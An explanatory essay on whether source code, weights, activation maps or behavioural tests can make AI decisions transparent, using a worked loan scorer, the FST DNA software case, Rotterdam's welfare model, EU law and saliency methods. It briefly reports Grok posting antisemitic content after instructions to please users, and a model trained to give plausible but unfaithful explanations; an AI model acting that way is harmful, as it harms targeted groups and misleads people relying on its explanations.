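# Can inspecting code or activation maps make AI decisions transparent?

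## What can be inspected when an AI system decides

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can know how a system works and why it produced a particular output. It matters most where organisations use software to make decisions about people. Lenders use such software to approve credit, and employers use it to filter job applicants. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observed that courts use it to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Scientists also depend on computer systems so opaque that they struggle to explain results or catch errors, according to *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020). One of the paper's examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where sorting software keeps only 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists there were considering using neural networks for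 this, and nobody would be able to reconstruct why such a network kept one collision and dropped another.

Many of these systems use machine learning. Programmers write a program that adjusts a set of numbers over many examples until the outputs fit, rather than writing the decision rule themselves. Engineers call this process training and its result a model. A neural network, a common kind of model, passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Someone asking why a network made a particular decision can therefore inspect several things, each containing different information.

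### A loan scorer worked by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs, income (x1) and debt (x2), in units where ordinary values fall between 0 and 2. The whole program is four lines long:

```
h1 = max(0, 1 - x1)
h2 = max(0, x2)
score = b + v1*h1 + v2*h2
approve = (score >= 0.5)
```

The function max(0, …) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. h1 and h2 are hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. h1 measures how far income falls short of 1, and h2 passes the debt on unchanged.

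These lines are *source code*, the instructions that people write to build, train and run a system. They don't include the values of b, v1 and v2. Those three numbers are the *weights*, also called *parameters*. Training sets them, and they then determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. In a real network, training would also set the numbers inside h1 and h2, but here they stay fixed to keep the arithmetic short. The *activations* are the values of h1 and h2 for one applicant, and the program computes them again for each new applicant.

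Suppose training produced b = 1, v1 = −1 and v2 = −0.5. An applicant with income 2 and debt 0.6 has no shortfall, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the lender approves. An applicant with no income and the same debt has a shortfall of 1, so the score is 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.3 and the lender refuses. Now suppose b = 0 and v1 = +1, with everything else unchanged.

| Weights | Income, debt | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
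|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, v1 = −1, v2 = −0.5 | 2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | approve |
| b = 1, v1 = −1, v2 = −0.5 | 0, 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | refuse |
| b = 0, v1 = +1, v2 = −0.5 | 2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | refuse |
| b = 0, v1 = +1, v2 = −0.5 | 0, 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | approve |

Changing the weights flips both decisions, although the code is identical. The activations are also identical. The applicant without income, for example, produces h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6 under either set of weights. Someone who has the code and activations therefore still needs the weights to determine the decision.

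With all this information, a little algebra gives the rule behind every decision. Provided debt is never negative, the first set of weights approves anyone whose debt is at most 1 and whose income is at least 0.5 plus half the debt. The second set perversely approves only poor applicants, those whose income is at most 0.5 minus half the debt. The two rules are not exact opposites, though the two applicants in the table make them look that way. Both rules refuse someone with income 0.5 and debt 0.6.

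### The same parts in a current language model

A language model takes in text, split into fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It too has code, weights and activations, and the code can be very short. *microgpt*, a single Python file by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dated February 2026, contains the full algorithm for training and running a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines. The model has 4,192 weights, according to *microgpt demystifying llms*. In Karpathy's view, everything that larger systems add "is just efficiency".

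The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model in commercial use, in April 2026. Its model card lists 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion take part in computing any one token (DeepSeek, 2026). A copy of its files on the public model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, includes 827 lines of code that define the network, 536 for low-level arithmetic and 155 for generating text. The total is 1,518 lines, or roughly one for every billion weights. A person reading one weight per second, without sleeping, would need about fifty thousand years to read them all.

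The comparison with Karpathy's file is loose, because his 200 lines also train the model and use no outside software, whereas DeepSeek's listed files only run the finished model and rely on general-purpose libraries. Still, DeepSeek's model has several hundred million times as many weights as Karpathy's, with less than eight times as much code.

Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Kimi K3, a larger model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot trained K3 further to make its successor, K3.1 Pro, and on the Kimi site it credits that training for the new model's gains. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

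### Several meanings of "transparent"

Anyone can download those trillion numbers, but having them is far from understanding them. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works. The key terms are also ambiguous. Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant, and Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that "transparency" can refer to properties of a system or to the situation of the people who face it.

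Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency about the system itself. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. The loan scorer's rule requires debt of at most 1 and income of at least 0.5 plus half the debt. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. In the loan scorer, this means knowing which unit measures the shortfall, which carries the debt, and how the third line combines them. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual data and hardware. Suppose the applicant "with no income" actually earns 2, but a blank field on the form reached the program as a zero. The rule and the code are both correct, so only a record of that run would show why the lender refused.

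Creel describes hidden faults in real systems. Cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the algorithm would not reveal the corrupted data. The scores that courts use to predict reoffending often count prior arrests. Where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the data carry that bias into sentencing, and someone who reads only the algorithm or the code would not see it. Astronomers on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. A language model's output can also depend on chance. In its instructions on Hugging Face, DeepSeek recommends settings under which the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a complete record of a run has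 to include the random draws.

Neural networks show that a system can be transparent in one way but not another. Creel writes that someone with the input and the weights can trace every unit's response through to the final classification, at least in smaller networks, and still not know how the learned procedure produces the result. A machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the learning algorithm that people wrote and the one it produces. Creel thinks that we know how the first works. Lipton argued in 2016 that we lacked even this understanding for deep networks, because researchers could not explain why the training methods were powerful or guarantee that they would work on a new problem.

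Lipton's strictest sense of transparency is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. A person can do this for the loan scorer with pencil and paper. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single token involves 49 billion weights, which would take about 1,550 years at one per second. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a large enough one is too much for anyone to work through, while a compact neural network may be manageable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this definition and limits the depth of its decision trees to satisfy it.

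Creel objects that stepping through one calculation explains one output but does not replace knowledge of the whole model. In the loan scorer, for example, h1 is 0 for the applicant with income 2, so the score is 0.7 whether v1 is −1 or +1. But with b = 1, changing v1 from −1 to +1 would raise the score of the applicant with no income from −0.3 to 1.7. A complete and correct account of the first decision therefore leaves out the value of v1, which determines the second. A person contesting a refusal may need only the reasons for that refusal, while a regulator who suspects the lender of mistreating poor applicants needs to know the rule the model applies to all applicants.

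### Why systems stay opaque

People affected by an AI system may fail to understand it for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three such reasons: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. A lender can keep its formula secret to protect it from competitors, but also to stop borrowers from raising their scores artificially. Lipton describes how borrowers improve their credit ratings by requesting higher credit limits while spending no more than before, which does not make them more able to repay. Disclosing the formula ends the secrecy but does little for applicants who cannot read code. They need education or an expert to act for them. The remaining source of opacity affects experts too. Burrell traced it to a mismatch between mathematical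 optimisation over very many dimensions and, in words that Creel quotes, "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

These causes are fairly easy to tell apart in the case of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek published the weights and the code for running them under a permissive licence, which removed most of the secrecy, though it describes the training data only by broad category. Many engineers can read the 1,518 lines of code. But access to the 1.6 trillion weights and a computer science education are not enough to understand what those numbers amount to. Whether anyone could ever completely understand a network of that size is a separate dispute.

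### Faithfulness and access

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Suppose the lender, using the first set of weights, tells the applicant with no income that the debt was too high. This explanation is plausible but wrong, because with no debt the score would have been 0, still below 0.5, whereas an income of 0.8 with the same debt would have led to approval. This check is a *counterfactual test*, in which we change one part of the input, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes.

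A model can be trained to give plausible explanations that may not be faithful to how a decision was made. In an example from Lipton, one model chose actions and researchers trained another to explain its strategy, using explanations from human players. The second model learned to sound like a person explaining, but its explanations did not necessarily describe what the first model was doing. People also give plausible but misleading explanations. Lipton cites admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" concealed racial or gender discrimination.

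How far anyone can check faithfulness depends on their access to the system. With *black-box access*, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* also lets them read and change the system's weights and activations. DeepSeek offers both kinds of access to V4, through an online interface and downloadable files. Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro online in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Where a developer keeps its weights private, outsiders have only black-box access unless the developer agrees to more.

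Above all, white-box access allows *intervention*, which means changing an activation or weight on purpose and measuring the effect on the output. If an investigator holds the shortfall unit, h1, at 0 while the program scores the applicant with no income, the score rises from −0.3 to 0.7 and the refusal becomes an approval, so the shortfall unit was a cause of the refusal. Anyone could have read that off the loan scorer's formula, but the experiment is useful in a network with trillions of weights, where nobody can find causes that way.

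People who want AI decisions explained disagree about which of these objects to inspect. Advocates of reading the source code argue that people wrote it, other people can check it, and it records what the makers built the system to do and which data they fed it. Others prefer pictures because they turn unreadable numbers into something a person can look at. They use the *saliency map*, a heatmap that scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to one output, and *activation visualisation*, any picture of what internal units respond to. Others would judge a system by *behavioural evidence*, meaning what can be learned from its inputs and outputs without looking inside, because the outputs are what affect people. Researchers who trace causes inside the network argue that only interventions on its weights and activations can establish what produced a given decision.

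## The case for reading the source code, and how far it reaches

Advocates of reading the source code start from the principle, older than computers, that people should be able to examine the evidence against them and know the rules used to judge them. They argue that this right should extend to software when it produces the evidence or applies the rules. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about criminal trials, where developers have often persuaded courts to treat their programs as trade secrets.

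Reading code also has practical advantages over reading a description of it. A manual or an expert witness can describe a program wrongly, whereas the code is what the computer runs. Code also preserves its writers' choices, such as a cut-off, and their comments about what a step is for. A reader who knows what should be there can spot a missing check, and anyone with two versions can see what changed.

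### An undisclosed step in a DNA program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. The program reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA data from the sample. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the sample, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that the defendant did not. A ratio of 100 means the data would be 100 times as probable if the defendant had contributed as if the defendant had not. A ratio below 1 favours the defendant. The office described ratios from 1 to 10 as "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, from 10 to 100 as "moderate", from 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and above that as "very strong".

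The FST calculates a separate ratio at each of 15 loci, places in the genome where people carry different variants, and multiplies the results. One locus can therefore reverse the outcome. If fourteen loci gave a combined ratio of 20 and the fifteenth gave 0.02, the final ratio would be 0.4, which favours the defendant. Without the fifteenth locus, the program would report 20, which the office would call moderate support for the prosecution.

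For years the office refused to let defence experts examine the code, even if they agreed to keep it secret. In July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled that the code was relevant and admissible, at least at a hearing on whether to allow the expert evidence, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. ProPublica reported that she was the first judge to make the laboratory give the code to the defence. The laboratory used the FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017.

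The defence expert Nathaniel Adams then found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. Even a beginner can learn from the programmer's comment above it that it removes data when certain frequencies add up to more than 0.97. For each locus, the function adds up how common the variants found in the sample are in each of four reference populations. If the total reaches 97% in any of the four, the program deletes that locus from the calculation without notifying the user. A total that high means the sample contains nearly all the variants that people commonly carry, so the locus reveals little about most suspects. But a defendant who carries one of the few missing variants may lose evidence of innocence.

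The state's Commission on Forensic Science had approved the FST based on a validation study done before this change. The office began using the program in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, and brought it back in June with modifications that it did not report to the Commission. One of the office's assistant directors later swore that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". But according to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, the function contradicted the method that the laboratory had described in testimony and peer-reviewed publications.

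Reading the code showed that the function existed and that it could discard evidence helpful to a defendant. Matthews and colleagues had to run the program to learn how often it did so. They processed 439 mixtures with known contributors, taken from the office's validation study, with the function switched on and then off. The function deleted loci in 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7%.

The effect on results was smaller. The verbal label changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed. The researchers also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. They report that the function skewed the ratios for non-contributors towards inclusion. Five results changed from correctly excluding someone to wrongly including them, and four changed the other way. The paper's tables list 23 false inclusions with the function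 on and 23 with it off. Matthews and colleagues contrast this 0.08% rate with the 0.03% reported in the original validation study. Since the rate is the same with the function on or off, the higher figure probably comes more from their choice of mixtures than from the function.

An unchanged total is little comfort to someone the program newly implicates, who could not have known that it had dropped data. The code also left some things unknown. The version from before the change has never been made public, so the researchers could only imitate it by disabling the function. They found no evidence that anyone meant to disadvantage defendants, and they describe the change as a sloppy fix for totals that sometimes exceeded 100%. Such totals should be impossible, but laboratory errors can produce them.

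Judge Caproni later unsealed the code at the request of journalists. In ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the defence lawyer Christopher Flood said that everyone with an FST report "now gets to find out to what extent that was inaccurate". To find out, each of them would also need the data from their own sample and somebody able to run the program. Reviewers of TrueAllele, a competing DNA program, also needed to run the program they were examining. At first they could take notes only with pen and paper, and they lobbied until they got a copy they could run and test, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

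### The instructions behind Grok's posts

The FST applies rules that people wrote. Reading can also help explain the behavior of a system built on a neural network, if the cause is something people wrote around the network. For example, a chatbot usually receives a *system prompt*, instructions that the operator's software places before the user's message. These instructions are in ordinary English, but like source code, people write them and they are separate from the weights.

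In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The company traced the posts to a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update, which was live for 16 hours, had unexpectedly given Grok outdated instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging, as quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. In xAI's view, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to please the user. The company blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI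 apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

This explanation was useful because it identified particular sentences and a particular period. Engineers could delete the sentences, and xAI published the new system prompt for outsiders to read. But the account came from the company responsible, and there were other possible causes. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek concluded that Grok's training had probably contributed as well. Musk gave another explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

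To separate these causes, someone would have to give the same model the same posts and remove one instruction at a time. Even a clear result would leave part of the behaviour unexplained. An instruction to sound human does not mention Hitler, and many people could follow it without writing anything antisemitic. Grok's response to it depended on what the network had learned, which the instructions do not show.

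### When the rule is in the weights

X has itself published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' feeds. The first release, in March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, showed that the program scores each candidate post with a formula of this kind:

score = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + … + wn·pn

Each p is the probability that the user will respond to the post in a certain way, and each w is the weight engineers gave that response. Twitter's documentation on GitHub listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 for a report. So if a post had a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of such a reply, the like would add 0.05 to its score and the reply would add 0.75.

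This showed the public which reactions the company wanted and how much it valued each. But the probabilities came from a neural network with about 48 million weights, and Twitter released neither those weights nor the data used to train them. Readers could therefore learn that a post scores higher when it is likely to draw replies, but they couldn't work out which posts the network would rate as likely to draw them, or why a particular user saw a particular post.

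Readers also found a label in the code that marked whether Musk had written a post. Twitter's engineers said they used it only to collect statistics and soon deleted it. Outsiders could not run the complete system to see whether the label made any difference.

In January 2026 X published the code of a rebuilt system. According to its documentation, engineers had removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules, and a network adapted from Grok now predicted users' reactions from their past behaviour. The release did not include the weights of the network in use. Readers could also learn less from the code than from the 2023 release, because fewer of the choices were written into it.

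Releasing the learned model along with the code does not necessarily solve the problem. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes how reporters from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* examined a model that Rotterdam used until 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. They obtained the code and the trained model through freedom-of-information requests, and the city inadvertently gave them the training data too. The model took 315 pieces of information about a person and passed them through 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by a series of simple questions. It then combined the trees' results into a risk score.

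A person can read any one of those trees, but the final score depends on all 500. The same characteristic may raise the score in one tree and lower it in another, depending on the welfare recipient's other characteristics. So the reporters invented profiles of recipients, varied their characteristics and ran the model to see how the score changed. They found that it tended to rise for women, parents and people who did not speak Dutch well.

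The reporters could not have reached that result without the disclosures in Rotterdam, which let them run the model. The list of inputs was also revealing by itself, because it included caseworkers' subjective judgements about people. But the reporters found out who received high scores through experiments. These showed how the score responded to a characteristic and could not show whether the people with the highest scores had broken any rules.

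### Is disclosed code necessary, or enough?

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who were computer scientists and lawyers, argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding automated decisions to account. They pointed out that even someone who understands a program's code cannot tell by reading it whether the organisation used that program to decide their case. If the program includes a lottery, the code shows how it draws random numbers but not whether an official reran the draw until a favoured person won. And when a program learns from data, the code may contain little of the rule it ends up applying.

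Their argument that disclosure is unnecessary rests on cryptography. They first define a modest goal, *procedural regularity*, which means that an organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everybody. A lender could prove this without revealing the rule, in three steps:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to its rule. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents, and the lender cannot later swap them.
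2. For each applicant, the lender applies the rule and announces the decision, along with a commitment to the data that it used.
3. The lender supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, produces the announced decision. The check reveals nothing else about either.

An applicant could then be sure that the lender had not invented a special rule to refuse them. A court could also order the lender to open the envelope, and would know that the rule inside was genuine.

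A terrible rule can still satisfy procedural regularity. The version of the loan scorer that approves only poor applicants would pass every check above if the lender applied it consistently. Kroll and colleagues recognise this and propose that designers also prove other properties, such as that a rule never uses forbidden information, but someone has to think of each property first. If the medical examiner's office had published a commitment when the state approved the FST, anyone could have detected in June 2011 that the program had changed, five years before a court let an expert see it. But nobody would have thought to request a proof that the program never deletes a locus whose frequencies exceed 97%. Adams found the deletion step because he could look for problems without knowing in advance what they were.

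Kroll and colleagues are therefore right that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, and that some guarantees are possible without it. But this gives little reason to keep code secret where an independent expert could read it. Their stronger reasons for secrecy are practical, such as protecting personal data or preventing people from gaming the rules used to select tax returns for audit.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

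People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, as proof that reading programs is futile. The theorem concerns questions about what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If the answer to such a question is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible program.

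To prove this, suppose there were a perfect checker for the question "does this program ever refuse an applicant?" Take any program P and any input x, and write a new lending program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then refuses everyone. The new program refuses applicants if P stops on x, and otherwise runs forever without refusing anyone. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether P stops on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the perfect checker cannot exist. With small changes, the same construction works for other questions about behaviour.

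It follows that nobody can build an auditing tool that correctly determines, for every program, whether it discriminates. The theorem does not prevent a person or a tool from giving a correct verdict on a particular program. Programmers regularly prove things about individual programs, and a tool may work well in practice if it can sometimes answer "don't know". The theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text. For instance, a simple search can settle whether the FST's code contains a function that deletes loci.

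Rice's theorem is also a poor explanation of why neural networks are hard to understand. The theorem depends on programs that might run forever, but a network of fixed size performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps on each input and then stops. Since a computer can represent only finitely many inputs of a given size, one could in principle answer any question about the network's behaviour by trying them all. There are far too many inputs to do this in practice, but Rice's theorem has no bearing on how much computation a task takes.

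### What European law lets people see

European law now gives people rights to explanations and gives regulators some access to code. The leading case shows why the law treats these as different things. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. Yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

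An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

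In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It also held that a company cannot satisfy this right merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

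The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the refused loan applicant that an income of 0.8 would have been enough. Such an answer is more useful to most people than a formula, but it is harder to check. The word "actually" in the judgment means the explanation must be faithful, yet CK could not tell from a short statement whether the company really ran the calculation.

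When a company claims a trade secret, the Court of Justice requires it to show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but they are not entitled to source code. The right covers decisions that rely on the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that assess credit or filter job applications, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly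 significant effects on the person, who must also believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, even if it did not build the system. Unlike the GDPR provision in CK's case, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The consumer federation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), considers the right essential for accountability and redress.

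Regulators can obtain source code only as a last resort. The national authorities that police high-risk systems get full access to the developer's documentation and to the data used for training and testing. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, they may see the source code only if they make a reasoned request. The code must also be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and tests and audits based on the developer's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

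This order suits a system like Rotterdam's, where the data and test cases revealed more than the code did. The FST is a harder case because its documentation left out the hidden step, so a regulator who began with the documents would have found no reason there to ask for the code. Tests might have helped, since the calculation would have changed for almost a quarter of the mixtures if the validation study had been repeated after June 2011. But a regulator would have needed a reason to repeat a study the program had already passed.

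The EU amended the Act's timetable in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 74, 86 and 92 apply from the general date of 2 August 2026 in the amended *Article 113*. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls this new schedule the most important practical change.

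The delay weakens provisions that nominally apply already. Until December 2027, an authority will struggle to argue that it needs an Annex III system's code to check compliance with requirements that do not yet bind the developer. Article 86 does not depend on those requirements, but it refers to "high-risk" systems, so an organisation could argue that the right it grants has no effect until the classification rules apply. CK's right under the GDPR does not depend on any of these dates.

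The Digital Omnibus also gave the European Commission's AI Office the powers of a national authority, including Article 74's access to data and code, over some AI systems. With some exceptions, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The AI Office can make a simple request, which the company may decline, or issue a binding decision backed by fines.

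General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, come under a different provision. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance when other information is insufficient. For this purpose the Commission may demand access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and on its own it usually gives only black-box access. Article 92 does not require the Commission to exhaust other tests before it asks for code.

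Source code is the only component that Article 92 names, although it contains very little of what determines these models' answers. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work, expressly added other components to the access the Commission may request. These include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

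## The case for heatmaps and pictures of activations

European evaluators can now demand a model's weights and look at its internal state while it runs, but they receive billions of numbers. Researchers who favour heatmaps and activation visualisations want to turn those numbers into pictures a person can take in at a glance. A radiologist who has never read code can see that the brightest patch of a heatmap lies outside the patient's lungs. The heatmap is also specific to that patient, whereas the network's code is the same for everyone.

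Most of these methods began with image classifiers, networks that take in an image's pixels and compute a score for each class of object, such as "dog" or "airliner". Researchers call the numbers in a saliency map *attributions*. The methods calculate attributions differently, and even the loan scorer, with only two inputs, shows why this matters.

### The plain gradient

If a score were just a weighted sum of pixels, each pixel's weight would show its importance. A deep network's score is far more complicated, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it well. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their saliency maps on this approximation:

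S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at the image I₀

S(I) is the network's score for one class, given the image I. Each entry of w, the *gradient*, measures how fast the score changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay fixed. The map shows the size of each entry, ignoring its sign. A colour image has three entries per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the map uses the largest. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, produces the whole gradient.

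Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images labeled with what each contained but not where. They used its saliency maps to guide a program that separates objects from backgrounds, and entered the result in a 2013 contest for locating objects. Their entry failed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from marked locations. The maps apparently carried useful information about where the objects were, although the network had not been trained to find them.

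A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but decisions often depend on large ones. Under the original weights (b = 1, v1 = −1, v2 = −0.5), the lender approves the loan applicant with income 2 and debt 0.6. Raising or lowering that income slightly leaves the shortfall at 0, so the gradient for income is 0. For debt it is −0.5. A heatmap of these gradients would highlight only debt, yet setting the income to 0 would lower the score from 0.7 to −0.3 and turn the approval into a refusal.

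The gradient can also produce identical heatmaps for opposite decisions. Under the reversed weights (b = 0, v1 = +1, v2 = −0.5), the lender refuses the same applicant, but the gradient is still 0 for income and −0.5 for debt.

### Occlusion

A more direct approach is to cover part of the input and see what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The attribution of a region R is the resulting fall in the score:

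A(R) = S(x) − S(x with R covered)

In one example, a square covers part of a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". This counterfactual test is repeated across the whole image and requires only black-box access.

The drawbacks of occlusion are that it needs a new run of the network for every position of the square and that it produces strange images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that a score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. The map then partly records how the network responds to grey squares.

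### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues noticed the same flat-slope problem that affects the loan scorer. Their example was the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is exactly how the scorer treats income under the original weights. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is 0.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the slopes along the way instead of measuring them only at the end. The user picks a *baseline* input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, averages the gradient for each feature along that line, and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved:

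IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For the approved applicant and a baseline of no income and no debt, the line passes through the points (2α, 0.6α):

- Income has a slope of 1 until it reaches 1, halfway along the line, and a slope of 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, and income moved by 2, so its attribution is +1.
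- Debt has a slope of −0.5 throughout and moved by 0.6, so its attribution is −0.3.

The attributions sum to 0.7, which is the difference between the score at the input (0.7) and the score at the baseline (0). The sum always equals this difference, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. This helps catch errors in the calculation, because in practice a computer averages the slopes at a limited number of points. With only ten points, income's attribution would be 0.8 instead of 1, and the total would be 0.5 instead of 0.7. The researchers found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer.

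| Method, for income 2 and debt 0.6 | Original weights (approve): income, debt | Reversed weights (refuse): income, debt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, −0.5 | 0, −0.5 |
| Occlusion, replacing each input with 0 | +1, −0.3 | −1, −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | +1, −0.3 | −1, −0.3 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients agree on the loan scorer because it adds the effects of income and debt. They can disagree when one input's effect depends on another. For example, a lender might cap each loan at the smaller of the applicant's income and collateral. An applicant with income 1 and collateral 3 then has a cap of 1. Removing either input reduces the cap to 0, so occlusion credits each with 1, and the total is twice the cap. Integrated gradients from zero give all the credit to income, because it is the smaller amount all along the line from zero to the applicant's values. A third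 approach, based on the *Shapley value* from economics, adds the inputs one at a time in every order and averages the effect of each. It gives income and collateral half the credit each.

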